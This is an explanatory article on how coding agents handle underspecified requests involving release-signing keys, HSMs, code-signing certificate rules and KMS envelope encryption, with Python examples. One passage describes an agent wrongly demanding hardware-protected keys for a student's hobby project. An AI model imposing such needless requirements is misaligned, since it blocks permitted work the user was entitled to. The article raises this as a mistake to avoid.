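# Underspecified coding requests: how much a model should infer about keys, certificates and deployment

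## Incomplete requests, keys and certificates

People who ask a language model for code rarely describe everything the code depends on. A request is underspecified when it leaves out a fact that the correct result depends on. Often that fact is about the deployment context: the machines the code will run on, the cloud services around it, the keys and certificates that already exist, and the legal duties of whoever runs it. A chatbot that returns a few lines of code can leave the reader to fill the gap. A coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, has to resolve that gap because it delivers a working program.

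Take the request "write a script that signs our releases". A software company publishes each new version of its product as an archive file. It wants to attach a digital signature, so that customers can check that the file came from the company and that nobody altered it on the way. One correct script, in Python, reads a secret key from a file and computes the signature itself:

```python
from pathlib import Path
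from cryptography.hazmat.primitives import hashes, serialization
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.asymmetric import padding

archive = Path("product-2.4.tar.gz").read_bytes()
pem = Path("release-key.pem").read_bytes()
key = serialization.load_pem_private_key(pem, password=None)

signature = key.sign(archive, padding.PKCS1v15(), hashes.SHA512())
Path("product-2.4.tar.gz.sig").write_bytes(signature)
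```

Another correct script never sees the key. It opens a session with a device, finds the key by its label, and has the device do the signing:

```python
import os
from pathlib import Path
import pkcs11

archive = Path("product-2.4.tar.gz").read_bytes()
driver = pkcs11.lib(os.environ["PKCS11_MODULE"])
device = driver.get_token(token_label="release-signing")

with device.open(user_pin=os.environ["SIGNING_PIN"]) as session:
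    key = session.get_key(
        object_class=pkcs11.ObjectClass.PRIVATE_KEY, label="release-key")
    signature = key.sign(archive)
Path("product-2.4.tar.gz.sig").write_bytes(signature)
```

The calls in the first script follow *RSA*, a page in the manual for cryptography, a Python encryption library. Those in the second follow *Applied PKCS #11*, the guide to python-pkcs11, a library for devices that share a standard interface called PKCS #11. Given the same RSA key, the two scripts would write identical signature files, because the signature format used here involves no randomness, so a test that compares outputs would not distinguish the scripts. (The cryptography manual recommends a newer format, PSS, for new applications, but the older one is the device library's default and so is used here.) The request gives no reason to prefer either script, but a company whose key cannot leave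 its device has no key file for the first script to read, and a company without a device cannot use the second.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of a private key, which is kept secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. The private key is used to sign and decrypt, and the public key to check signatures and encrypt. A valid signature on a file shows that whoever signed it had the matching private key, but not who that was. A thief who copies `release-key.pem` can therefore sign malware that will pass every customer's signature check.

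Customers also need to know whose public key they hold. They can learn this from a certificate, a signed document that binds a name, such as a company's or a website's, to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a CA as a trusted third party that validates a website's identity before issuing the certificate. A company can also run its own CA for internal systems.

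Every program that checks certificates relies on a trust store, the file or system list of CAs it accepts. *TLS Terminology*, from the documentation for the certificate management tool cert-manager, defines a certificate as publicly trusted if most reasonably up-to-date computers can verify it with the trust store they already have. A machine can't verify a certificate from a company's own CA until someone adds that CA to the machine's trust store.

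The device in the second script is a hardware security module (HSM). NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in the glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and provides cryptographic processing. Because the device does the processing, a program can send it data and get back a signature without ever holding the key. A key management service (KMS) offers much the same functions over a network, usually in the cloud. In AWS's version, customers create, use and delete keys entirely inside the service, HSMs protect the keys, and written policies determine which users can access them. Code that uses a KMS therefore contains a network call and some means of proving identity instead of the path to a key file.

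### What a request can leave out

The agent can find some of the missing facts itself. The repository may contain an automated release job that calls a signing tool, or a document on how to publish a version. A configuration file may name a KMS key. An environment variable such as `PKCS11_MODULE`, which gives the location of a device's driver, would be strong evidence that somebody has set up a device. Searching for these first would spare the user unnecessary questions.

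The agent cannot learn other facts by reading the code, because only certain people know them or they are in a contract it cannot open. For example, the security team may have ordered an HSM that arrives next month, one of two keys in the same folder may be retired, or a customer may have made hardware protection a condition of purchase.

Users are happy to leave some choices open, such as the name of the signature file or the wording of an error message, and the agent can simply pick. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to recognise such choices: a question is worth asking only if its plausible answers lead to programs that behave differently. A model writes three programs under each of two possible answers, all six are run on the same inputs, and the question is dropped unless the two groups give reliably different outputs. This suits questions about edge cases and output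 formats. It would fail on the signing request, dropping the question of where the key is kept, because both scripts produce the same signature from the same key. The scripts differ in where they can run and who can steal the key, which the output doesn't show. Fang and colleagues note that a failed check does not prove two programs equivalent.

How often deployment facts go missing depends on the kind of request. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the gaps in 112 badly underspecified bug reports from open-source projects into six categories, and only 3% of the reports lacked details of version or environment. In their statistical analysis, this category still had the third-highest weight for whether an agent fixed the bug, behind error information and implementation details, though the margins of error overlap. These reports concern existing code that strangers must be able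 to run, so the setting is mostly public. Such details are probably missing much more often when a company requests a new internal tool, because no outsider has seen the setting.

### Four responses

An agent that notices a gap in a request can look for the missing information. For the signing script, it can read the release job, search the repository for the names of signing tools, and list the relevant environment variables. This uses some machine time but doesn't take up the user's time.

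The model can ask a clarifying question, ideally one the user can answer in one line, such as "Is the release key stored in a file, or in an HSM or cloud key service?"

The model can proceed on a stated assumption, which is a guess it reports so that the user can correct it. For example, it might write, "This script expects the key in `release-key.pem`. If your key is in a device, the signing step has to change." A guess it doesn't report is a silent assumption, which the user may discover only when the script fails or an auditor finds the key file.

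Or the agent can write the code so that the choice is easy to change. In the signing script, only the signing step depends on where the key is stored; the code that finds the archive, writes the result and reports errors stays the same. If the agent puts the signing step in one small function that takes bytes and returns a signature, moving from a file to a device means replacing only that function.

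These approaches work well together. A sensible agent might search first, ask one question if it finds nothing conclusive, and still isolate the signing step in case the answer changes later.

### When a question pays

Whether to ask comes down to a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's default is wrong, L the cost of discovering that late, q the chance that the user can answer the question, and c the cost of asking it. An agent that proceeds silently expects to lose p × L. An agent that asks always pays c, and still loses L when the default is wrong and the user could not correct it, which happens with probability p × (1 − q). Subtract one from the other, and the question pays when

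p × q × L > c.

The time saved by asking the user a question varies widely, as two examples with illustrative numbers show. For a production signing tool, suppose that defaulting to a key file has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that fixing the mistake after a late discovery takes 16 hours. That time covers rewriting the script, creating a new key, re-signing the published releases and telling customers about the change. Suppose also that the user can answer nine times in ten, and that answering takes six minutes (0.1 hour). The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.9 × 16 = 2.88 hours, nearly 29 times as long as answering takes. For a throwaway test on a developer's own laptop, suppose a 2% chance of error and a half-hour repair. The expected saving is then 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.009 hour, or about 32 seconds, which doesn't justify a six-minute question.

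Searching the repository and using a modular design change the inputs. In the table below, a search finds good evidence for one design, which lowers p to 0.01, while a replaceable signing function lowers L to one hour. All the figures are again illustrative, and q stays at 0.9 and c at 0.1 hour.

| Case | p | L (hours) | p × q × L (hours) | Does a question pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production signing tool | 0.2 | 16 | 2.88 | Yes |
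| Throwaway local test | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.009 | No |
| Signing tool, after a search | 0.01 | 16 | 0.144 | Yes, narrowly |
| Signing tool, replaceable function | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 | Yes, narrowly |
| Signing tool, both | 0.01 | 1 | 0.009 | No |

With 16 hours at stake, even a 1% doubt justifies a six-minute question. It takes both the search and the replaceable function to bring the production tool down to the level of the laptop test. The search can also overturn the default. An agent that finds a device driver in the release job should switch to the device design, and p then measures the remaining doubt about that design.

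Making a function replaceable saves the hours spent rewriting code, but it cannot undo exposure. Once a private key has sat unencrypted on a shared build machine, replacing the function doesn't remove any copies of the file. The company still needs a new key, and that part of L remains.

The rule above makes asking look better than it should by comparing it with silence. A fairer comparison is with stating the assumption in a note. Suppose the user of the production tool reads and acts on the note half the time, and that an immediate correction takes half an hour. The expected loss is then 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 16) = 1.65 hours, against 3.2 for silence and 0.42 for asking. If the user acts on nine notes in ten, the loss drops to 0.41 hours, about the same as for asking. A note near the top of a short reply may be acted on that often, but one buried in a long summary of changes probably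 won't be.

### Where the rule comes from

Decision theorists call the left-hand side of the rule the value of information, meaning how much better a decision turns out, on average, if one learns something before making it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, taking it from a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. It defines the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. In the signing case, the best action is worth −p × L now and −p × (1 − q) × L after asking, so the difference is p × q × L, the same as before.

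Under this formulation, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most likely guess. If a key file is right 80% of the time but wastes 16 hours when wrong, its expected loss is 3.2 hours. If the device design is right only 20% of the time but wastes two hours when wrong, because the script stops with a clear error on the first run, its expected loss is 1.6 hours, which makes it the better default even though it is less likely to be right.

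*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to office software. It described LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. Horvitz trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate the probability that the user wanted help with a given message. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with the fields filled in, depending on which had the highest expected utility.

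Each option's utility depends on whether the user wants help, so its expected utility changes linearly with the probability that they do. Suppose acting scores 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, doing nothing scores 0.2 if they want help and 1 if not, and asking scores 0.8 either way. Doing nothing is then best below a probability of 0.25, acting is best above 0.8, and asking is best in between. The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability before opening one.

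In a coding task, somebody has already asked for the work, so the lower threshold mostly doesn't apply. The remaining threshold, between asking the user and acting, is p = c / (q × L) in the rule's notation. It is 0.7% for the production signing tool and 22% for the laptop test.

Two more of Horvitz's twelve principles match responses described above. One is to minimise the harm from poor guesses, which is a reason to state assumptions and use replaceable parts. The other is to do less, but correctly, when uncertainty is high. When LookOut could not identify the day of a proposed meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose.

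### Where the rule strains

Whether the model should ask depends on p, which it has to estimate. Dong and colleagues had models assign probabilities to what a user might want, and found the estimates reasonably accurate in an animal-guessing game but less so in medical diagnosis. For the production tool, an inaccurate estimate does little harm, because the question would still be worth asking if p were almost 29 times too high. Gaps that the model doesn't notice are a bigger problem, because its estimate for them is effectively zero. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 underspecified programming tasks and told it to ask where necessary. Of its questions, 59% addressed a gap that the benchmark's makers had marked as important, but it found only 15% of those gaps. Fang and colleagues' own method raised the share of gaps found to 37%, with 50% of questions addressing an important gap. Prompting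 a model to ask more is an imprecise remedy. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

L is hard to estimate for a different reason. It is an average in hours, and rare disasters are easy to overlook in an average. If one wrong default in a hundred leads to a stolen key and a 1,000-hour clean-up, that possibility alone adds ten hours to L. L also grows with delay because, as Fang and colleagues point out, later work builds on the agent's assumption and makes it harder to correct. The same question is therefore more useful before the agent starts coding than after it has written ten files.

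The user may also not know the answer. In *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems*, Fleming and Cohen (2001) made the decision to ask depend on whether the user has the knowledge, is willing to give it, and would understand the question. The chance q in the rule combines these three factors. In later slides, *The use of increasingly specific user models*, Fleming proposed refining the estimate for each user as the system gathers information about them.

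For coding agents, q can be low. Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed information from bug reports and had GPT-5 write clarifying questions about them. They judged only about 37% of the questions answerable, meaning that the full bug report contained the answer. A real user may know more or less than the report contains. Answerable questions tended to request something concrete, such as the Python version or a stack trace (the list of calls that led to an error). A typical unanswerable question was "What is the optimal version?" If q is 0.37 instead of 0.9 in the signing example, the expected saving is still 1.18 hours, so the question is worth asking.

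Another problem is that q and p may be linked. The default tends to be wrong at companies with unusual arrangements, and the developer making the request often doesn't know about those arrangements. It would be better to ask, "Does a security or platform team manage your signing keys, and whom should I check with?", which a developer who has never heard of an HSM can usually answer.

The value-of-information rule judges each question alone, so ten questions that each pass narrowly can still take up an hour of someone's time. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, agents that asked a fixed number of questions did better as the number rose, then worse as the penalty for asking overtook the benefit. Their agent, which applied the rule at each turn, matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did less well when the penalty was high. On a set of guessing games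 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where a right answer earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a disease, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 points per question. At 0.20 points it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero. It was still asking questions that were not worth the penalty, as one would expect from a model that overestimates what it will learn.

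Asking more questions can still raise total success. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details removed, found that models which asked selectively tended to gain more from each question. But GPT-5.2, which asked the most, also gained the most on software-engineering tasks, at 22 percentage points. Which model looks better depends on how disruptive the questions are. Vijayvargiya and colleagues got similar success with fewer questions by training a small model to ask about things that matter and that users know. With its help, a coding agent fixed 36.8% of 250 underspecified bugs using three questions each, compared with 35.6% using about five from GPT-5 and 22.4% with no questions. When they trained the small model without considering whether users could answer, success fell to 24.4%, two points above the rate with no questions.

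One answer can settle several questions. If the user says "The platform team signs everything through its HSM," the agent no longer needs to ask about the key's location, password or backup. An agent that asks its most valuable question first and then reconsiders the rest will ask fewer questions than an agent that sends a list.

When developers run coding agents overnight or inside automated pipelines, nobody is there to reply, so q is zero and, by the rule, no question is worth asking. When a user ignored LookOut, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, leaving the mailbox no worse off. A coding agent that disappears leaves the job undone, and one that waits delays the job until someone replies. For the signing tool, a silent guess loses 3.2 hours on average, so stopping for a whole night to avoid it could lose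 more time than it saves.

An agent working overnight usually has time to search further for the missing information and finish every part of the task that does not depend on it. It can isolate the signing step and put the open question at the top of its report. It should hold off on actions that cannot be reversed later, such as creating a new release key or publishing a signed file. If the signing function stops with the message "key location not configured", the user can fix it in a few minutes in the morning.

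## A release-signing script whose key must stay in hardware

The request "write a script that signs our releases" doesn't mention a key, so an agent that works from those words alone will probably create one. The usual way is to generate the key once and save it as a PEM file (a text format for keys and certificates):

```python
from pathlib import Path
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives import serialization
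from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.asymmetric import rsa

key = rsa.generate_private_key(public_exponent=65537, key_size=3072)
Path("release-key.pem").write_bytes(key.private_bytes(
    serialization.Encoding.PEM, serialization.PrivateFormat.PKCS8,
    serialization.NoEncryption()))
```

For each release, the script then loads that file and signs the archive, as in the earlier key-file example. All of this runs on any machine that has Python and the library, and the agent can test it in seconds. If the company's key has to stay in an HSM, though, almost none of it is usable. The program instead computes a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the archive, sends it to the device and gets a signature back:

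```python
import hashlib
import os
from pathlib import Path
import pkcs11

SHA256_PREFIX = bytes.fromhex("3031300d060960864801650304020105000420")

archive = Path("product-2.4.tar.gz").read_bytes()
digest = hashlib.sha256(archive).digest()

driver = pkcs11.lib(os.environ["PKCS11_MODULE"])
device = driver.get_token(token_label="release-signing")
with device.open(user_pin=os.environ["SIGNING_PIN"]) as session:
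    key = session.get_key(
        object_class=pkcs11.ObjectClass.PRIVATE_KEY, label="release-key")
    signature = key.sign(
        SHA256_PREFIX + digest, mechanism=pkcs11.Mechanism.RSA_PKCS)
```

The Python library translates these lines into a few calls defined in the *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025), published by the industry standards body OASIS. It opens the device with `C_OpenSession` and `C_Login`, finds the key with `C_FindObjects`, and signs with `C_SignInit` and `C_Sign`. The prefix identifies the digest method, as this signature format requires. The prefix and digest total 51 bytes whatever the archive's size, so the device does no more work for a two-gigabyte archive than for a small one.

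An administrator creates the key inside the device beforehand, so the second script doesn't create one and needs only the key's label.

### What the device changes

In PKCS #11, two attributes control whether a key can leave the device. If `CKA_SENSITIVE` is true or `CKA_EXTRACTABLE` is false, a program that tries to read the secret parts of the key in readable form gets an error. But a key that is sensitive and still extractable can leave the device "wrapped", meaning encrypted under another key, and anyone who controls that other key can unwrap it elsewhere. To keep the key in the device, an administrator therefore has to set `CKA_EXTRACTABLE` to false.

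The program also needs a login, usually a PIN. An administrator can require the PIN again for every signature by setting `CKA_ALWAYS_AUTHENTICATE`. OASIS describes some devices that take the PIN on their own keypad or read a fingerprint. The program can't supply either, so an overnight build can't sign anything unless someone is present. Repeated failures can also lock the PIN, so a build job that retries a failed login could lock the company out of its key.

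The choice of algorithm also depends on the device. A program should call `C_GetMechanismList` to find out what the device supports, because the version of the standard is only a rough guide. Entrust, for instance, notes that the library for its nShield devices includes some algorithms from later versions of PKCS #11 without fully supporting those versions.

Signing speed rarely matters for a script that signs one archive a month, but it matters a lot if the same script later signs every file in every nightly build. If the hardware made two signatures per second, for example, signing 2,000 files would take almost 17 minutes. The Unmitigated Risk blog post *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* describes performance as a common bottleneck, since manufacturers designed HSMs for systems that use their keys infrequently.

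A key kept in hardware is harder to back up for the same reason that it is harder to steal. A company can copy a PEM file to a safe, but it can't export a non-extractable key by the standard route, even in encrypted form. To have a spare, it needs either a method from the manufacturer for copying keys between its devices or a second key that customers already trust. If it has neither and the device fails, it can't sign another release with that key.

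Developers without a device can test the script with a software imitation such as SoftHSM, which offers the PKCS #11 interface on an ordinary computer. This checks the session handling, key search and signature format, but not whether the real device supports the algorithm or how it takes its PIN.

The build server has to reach the device too. Many companies build software on rented virtual machines that exist for only a few minutes, and nobody can plug a USB device into one. A networked HSM avoids that problem, but each new machine then needs the manufacturer's driver, a network route and a login. Alternatively, the company can build the archive on the rented machine and sign it in a separate job on a machine it controls.

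### Why changing the file path later is not enough

Suppose the company uses the first script for a month and then learns that the key must be in hardware. Changing the path won't help, because the device has no key file to read. The code that loads the key has to be removed, and so does any other code that expects a key object in memory. The build server probably stores a copy of the PEM file as a secret, and the backup system probably has a copy too.

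The company could import the existing key into the device and mark it non-extractable, but that setting applies only to the device's copy. Anyone with another copy of the key file can still produce valid signatures, and nobody can prove that every other copy has been deleted. The import also shows in `CKA_LOCAL`, an attribute that OASIS defines as true only if the device generated the key or copied it from one it had generated. For an imported key it is false, whatever the other settings.

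So the company needs a new key, and customers have to learn to trust it. If the product has an updater with the old public key built in, the change takes several steps:

1. An administrator generates a new key pair inside the device.
2. The company publishes an update that contains the new public key. It signs this update with the old key, because that is the only one customers' updaters accept.
3. After most customers have installed it, the company signs with the new key and publishes a further update that removes the old one.

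Until a customer installs that last update, a thief with the old key file can still sign malware that the customer's updater will accept. Anyone who skipped that update has to reinstall the product by hand. A certificate makes replacing the key easier, because customers' machines trust the CA rather than a particular key. The CA can issue a certificate for the new key and revoke the old certificate, although revocation may also invalidate earlier releases.

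Making the signing function replaceable saves little of this work. The agent can avoid the work only by not creating the wrong kind of key.

### Rules that make hardware compulsory

Some companies are required to keep their signing keys in hardware. The most widely applicable rules for signing software come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and suppliers of browsers and other software that relies on certificates. The rules cover publicly trusted code-signing certificates, which let an operating system show who published a program.

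These rules used to be looser. Morton (2022) explained in *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* that a publisher with an ordinary certificate could generate the key in software, which made it easy to share. Only extended validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, had a firm hardware requirement.

That changed on 1 June 2023. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), every publisher must now generate, store and use the private key in certified hardware. The device needs a rating of at least FIPS 140-2 level 2, from a US government scheme, or Common Criteria EAL 4+, from an international one. A publisher can comply in any of these ways:

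- use its own device;
- use a cloud service that keeps the key within certified hardware and logs all access to it;
- use a signing service, which holds the key and signs on the publisher's behalf.

A company can therefore satisfy the rule without owning a device. Even when hardware is compulsory, the PKCS #11 script may not be the right design, because some cloud and signing services have their own interfaces instead.

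The CA has to verify that the publisher complies. For example, it can ship a device with the key already inside, or check a statement, signed with the manufacturer's certificate, that the device generated the key as non-exportable. It can also accept a report from an approved auditor who watched the publisher create the key. A key that started out in a PEM file would fail all of these checks, because the rule covers both how the publisher generates the key and where they store it.

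The CA/Browser Forum's rules bind CAs directly and bind publishers only through the contract each publisher signs with its CA. They don't cover a company that runs its own CA only for internal purposes, as long as no software supplier distributes that CA's root certificate. They also don't apply to a key that has no code-signing certificate. A company that just posts its public key on its website and signs archives with the matching private key, as the example script does, may therefore keep the private key in a file under these rules.

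In March 2026, CA/Browser Forum members also reduced the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months to 460 days, or about 15 months. Renewals will be more frequent and may change both the certificate and the key label, so a signing script should read both from its configuration. The rules also require RSA keys to have at least 3,072 bits, so a CA must reject a certificate request for a 2,048-bit key.

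Under the old limit, a certificate issued on 31 May 2023, the day before the hardware rule took effect, could last until the end of August 2026 at most. Any publicly trusted code-signing certificate still valid in December 2026 therefore comes under the rule. An agent that finds one can be fairly sure that the private key is in hardware, unless the publisher has broken its contract.

Federal agencies must use cryptographic products that have passed the tests for FIPS 140, the US standard mentioned above. Private companies mostly encounter it through contracts, including those with CAs. The standard is moving from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives both 21 and 22 September 2026 as the date on which all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a historical list. Agencies can still buy and use those products for existing systems. According to an earlier NIST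 page, they could do so for new systems only until 21 September 2026, so an agency that builds a signing system now should look for a device with a FIPS 140-3 certificate. The code-signing rules still give FIPS 140-2 as the minimum for a publisher's device, but a company with an older device should ask its CA whether it accepts a historical certificate.

A request can also leave out the signing algorithm. A company may want a post-quantum algorithm, one designed to withstand quantum computers, but it can't use one with a public code-signing certificate yet because the rules list only RSA, ECDSA and DSA keys. The CA/Browser Forum's *2025-12-11 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025) record members noting that progress on post-quantum signing depended largely on Microsoft's platform. For archives signed without a certificate, the signing device limits the choice of algorithm.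 Futurex's *Post quantum cryptography*, a product manual page, advises customers to check which algorithms their installation offers before relying on them.

### When hardware is the wrong answer

An agent that knows these rules can make the opposite mistake and require an HSM where nobody needs one. For example, a student who publishes a small command-line tool may want to sign the archive. With the PKCS #11 script, the student would have to buy a device, install its driver, create a key and learn what a session is before signing anything. Any other maintainer who wanted to publish a release would need access to the same device. The project would probably stop signing its releases, leaving its users less protected than they would be with a key file.

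Companies react similarly. Unmitigated Risk describes some HSM customers who put many programs' keys in one shared compartment of a device because each extra compartment adds work, and others who give up on HSMs altogether.

Internal tests don't need a hardware key. Suppose a developer wants to check that the company's updater rejects a damaged archive. The test can generate a key in memory, sign an archive, change one byte and confirm that the updater rejects it. The key disappears when the test ends, and no customer ever trusts it. Requiring a hardware device would only stop the test from running on most developers' machines.

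A hobbyist who obtains a publicly trusted code-signing certificate must follow the same hardware rule as a large company. Code signing may get easier for individual developers. The CA/Browser Forum's *Final Minutes for the CAB Forum plenary Meeting March 26, 2026* (2026) record that Microsoft has presented proposals to make it more available to them. For now, a signing service is probably the simplest option for someone who needs a certificate but doesn't want to look after a device.

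### Theft and misuse

Even where an HSM is the right choice, it protects against less than people often expect. Unmitigated Risk argues that an HSM stops an attacker from stealing a key but usually does little to stop an attacker from using it. Programs need a credential to reach the device, and companies often leave that credential in a file or an environment variable on the build machine.

The script at the start of this section does this with `SIGNING_PIN`. An attacker who can run code on the build server can read the PIN, compute the digest of a malicious program and get the device to sign it. The device receives only 51 bytes, so it cannot distinguish a release from malware. If the HSM is on a network, the attacker can also copy the PIN and keep signing from any other machine that can connect to it.

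Hardware still matters a lot after a break-in. An attacker can use a stolen key file anywhere, for as long as customers trust the key. With an HSM, the company can stop new forgeries by changing the PIN or disconnecting the device. It still has to deal with whatever the attacker has already signed, and the device's logs may not help much, since Unmitigated Risk describes them as too sparse for useful monitoring. The signing script should therefore keep its own record of each digest, file name and build number on a machine the build server cannot alter. For important releases, the company can move signing into a separate job that starts only when a person approves it.

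There is some evidence that attackers target credentials rather than devices. Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo (2025), in *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud*, cite a security company's report of attackers who found build credentials in environment variables and command histories and used them to reach HSM-backed services. Their other cases are less direct evidence. In the 2019 breach at Capital One, a US bank, for example, the stolen credentials could have given access to encryption keys only if the bank had granted them that permission, which the paper doesn't establish.

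Abuse of code-signing certificates has also continued under the hardware rule. In June 2026, three years after the rule took effect, Microsoft proposed a system for sharing information about such abuse with CAs, after investigating an operation it calls Storm-1811. The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-06-11 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026) don't explain how the attackers got their signatures. But Microsoft's plan includes improving CAs' checks on their customers, which suggests that some abusers obtained certificates under false pretences. An HSM can't prevent that, because the key belongs to the abuser from the start.

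### What to look for, ask and assume

An agent can often settle the question by reading. The best single piece of evidence is a certificate, which contains no secrets and which developers therefore often keep in the repository. If there isn't one, the agent may be able to extract it from an installer that the company has already published. One command shows who issued it and when it expires:

```
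openssl x509 -in release.crt -noout -issuer -dates
```

| Found in the repository | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A valid code-signing certificate from a public CA | The key is in a device, a cloud service or a signing service |
| `PKCS11_MODULE`, a driver path or a `pkcs11:` address in the release job | The company already uses a device, and the job may give the key's label |
| A code-signing certificate from the company's own CA | The public rules don't apply, but company policy may |
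| A build secret that contains a PEM key | The company signs from a file today, whether or not its policy allows that |
| One maintainer, no certificate and no release job | A key file is probably fine |

If the agent finds a device, it can check the list of supported algorithms without logging in. It shouldn't guess PINs or sign test files with the production key. A wrong PIN can count toward a lockout, and signing a test file puts a valid production signature on something customers should never receive.

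If the repository doesn't show whether the key must stay in hardware, the model should ask, "Does your release key have to stay in a hardware device or a signing service, for example because you have a code-signing certificate from a public CA?" A developer who has never handled the key may still know whether the company pays for a certificate. Asking "Do you want to use an HSM?" would be worse because it makes a requirement sound like a preference, and many people would say no.

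If nobody answers and the software is a company's product, the agent should assume hardware may be required. It can write everything except the connection to the production key, test the script with a temporary key in memory, and put a note like this at the top of its reply: "This script does not create a release key, because yours may have to be created inside a hardware device. Before the first release, connect `sign_digest` to your device, signing service or key file." If hardware isn't required, the company loses a few minutes creating a key file.

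For a personal project with no certificate, the better assumption is a passphrase-protected key file stored outside the repository. The note should mention that a public code-signing certificate would require a new key in hardware, so the developer can decide before users start to rely on the old key.

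## Encrypting customer records when the company runs a key service

A company may use its signing key only a few times a month but need the key that protects customer data every time someone opens an account page. Where it keeps the data key therefore affects the database, the network and the monthly bill as well as the code.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to "encrypt the customer's tax number before saving it". An agent that works from those words alone will probably choose AES, a standard cipher in which one secret key both encrypts and decrypts, and read the key from an environment variable:

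```python
import base64
import os
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

KEY = base64.b64decode(os.environ["TAX_NUMBER_KEY"])

def encrypt_tax_number(tax_number):
    nonce = os.urandom(12)
    return nonce + AESGCM(KEY).encrypt(nonce, tax_number.encode(), None)
```

The nonce is a random value that makes two encryptions of the same number look different. The cryptography is sound, and the approach may be enough for a small business with one server and no key service. A worse version puts the key in the source file, where everyone with access to the repository can copy it.

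If the company runs a key management service (KMS), its security team probably doesn't want applications to hold long-lived keys. If the key is stored in an environment variable, every server holds a key that decrypts the whole table. Anyone who obtains that key and a copy of the database can read every tax number on their own computer, and the company will have no record that they did.

### Envelope encryption

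The simplest KMS design sends the tax number itself to the service. *Encrypt*, a reference page for AWS KMS, gives a limit of 4,096 bytes for direct encryption with a symmetric key and mentions a personal identifier as suitable data. That is enough for a tax number but not for a scanned tax form. With a 2,048-bit RSA key and the padding AWS recommends, the limit drops to 190 bytes.

Envelope encryption avoids the limit. The application encrypts each record itself with a data key, and the service protects only the data key. AWS's *GenerateDataKey* describes the sequence:

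1. The application calls `GenerateDataKey` and names a KMS key, which stays inside the service.
2. The service returns two copies of a new random data key. `Plaintext` is ready to use, and `CiphertextBlob` is wrapped under the KMS key.
3. The application encrypts the record with the plaintext data key.
4. It stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted record and erases the plaintext key from memory.
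5. To read the record later, it sends the wrapped key to `Decrypt`, uses the plaintext key that comes back, and erases that too.

In Python, this becomes:

```python
import os
import boto3
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

kms = boto3.client("kms")
KEY_ID = os.environ["KMS_KEY_ID"]  # a name, not a secret

def encrypt_tax_number(customer_id, tax_number):
    reply = kms.generate_data_key(
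        KeyId=KEY_ID, KeySpec="AES_256",
        EncryptionContext={"customer": customer_id})
    nonce = os.urandom(12)
    ciphertext = nonce + AESGCM(reply["Plaintext"]).encrypt(
        nonce, tax_number.encode(), None)
    return ciphertext, reply["CiphertextBlob"]

def decrypt_tax_number(customer_id, ciphertext, wrapped_key):
    reply = kms.decrypt(
        KeyId=KEY_ID, CiphertextBlob=wrapped_key,
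        EncryptionContext={"customer": customer_id})
    return AESGCM(reply["Plaintext"]).decrypt(
        ciphertext[:12], ciphertext[12:], None).decode()
```

The encryption context is a set of labels that the application must repeat exactly when it decrypts. If someone copies one customer's encrypted number and wrapped key into another customer's row, the labels no longer match and `Decrypt` fails. The labels can appear in logs, so the customer ID should be an internal number rather than an email address. The code can't fully follow AWS's advice to erase the plaintext key from memory after use, because Python has no reliable way to overwrite a `bytes` value. The key may therefore stay in memory for a while after the function ends.

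Google and Microsoft offer the same pattern with different calls. On Google Cloud KMS, the application usually generates the data key itself and wraps it with `encrypt`. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault has operations named `wrapKey` and `unwrapKey`.

### What the key service changes

The database needs another column for the wrapped key, which can be larger than the data it protects. A nine-digit tax number takes up 37 bytes after AES encryption, including the nonce and a 16-byte integrity check, while the wrapped key in AWS's sample response takes up 167. AWS allows up to 6,144 bytes for a wrapped key, which is a reason to make the column variable in length.

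AWS KMS lets the company grant permission to encrypt and decrypt separately, whereas any program with a shared AES key can do both. The company can give the sign-up page permission for `GenerateDataKey` only, so that it can save new tax numbers but not read old ones, and give the tax-reporting job permission for `Decrypt`. An intruder who takes over the reporting job can still use the service to unwrap keys, much as an intruder on a build server can misuse an HSM.

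AWS logs calls to its key service. A sample log entry for `GenerateDataKey` shows who made the call, when, from which network address and with which KMS key. For `Decrypt`, AWS leaves the ciphertext and plaintext out of the log. An investigator can therefore find out which program unwrapped a key without the log exposing any secrets.

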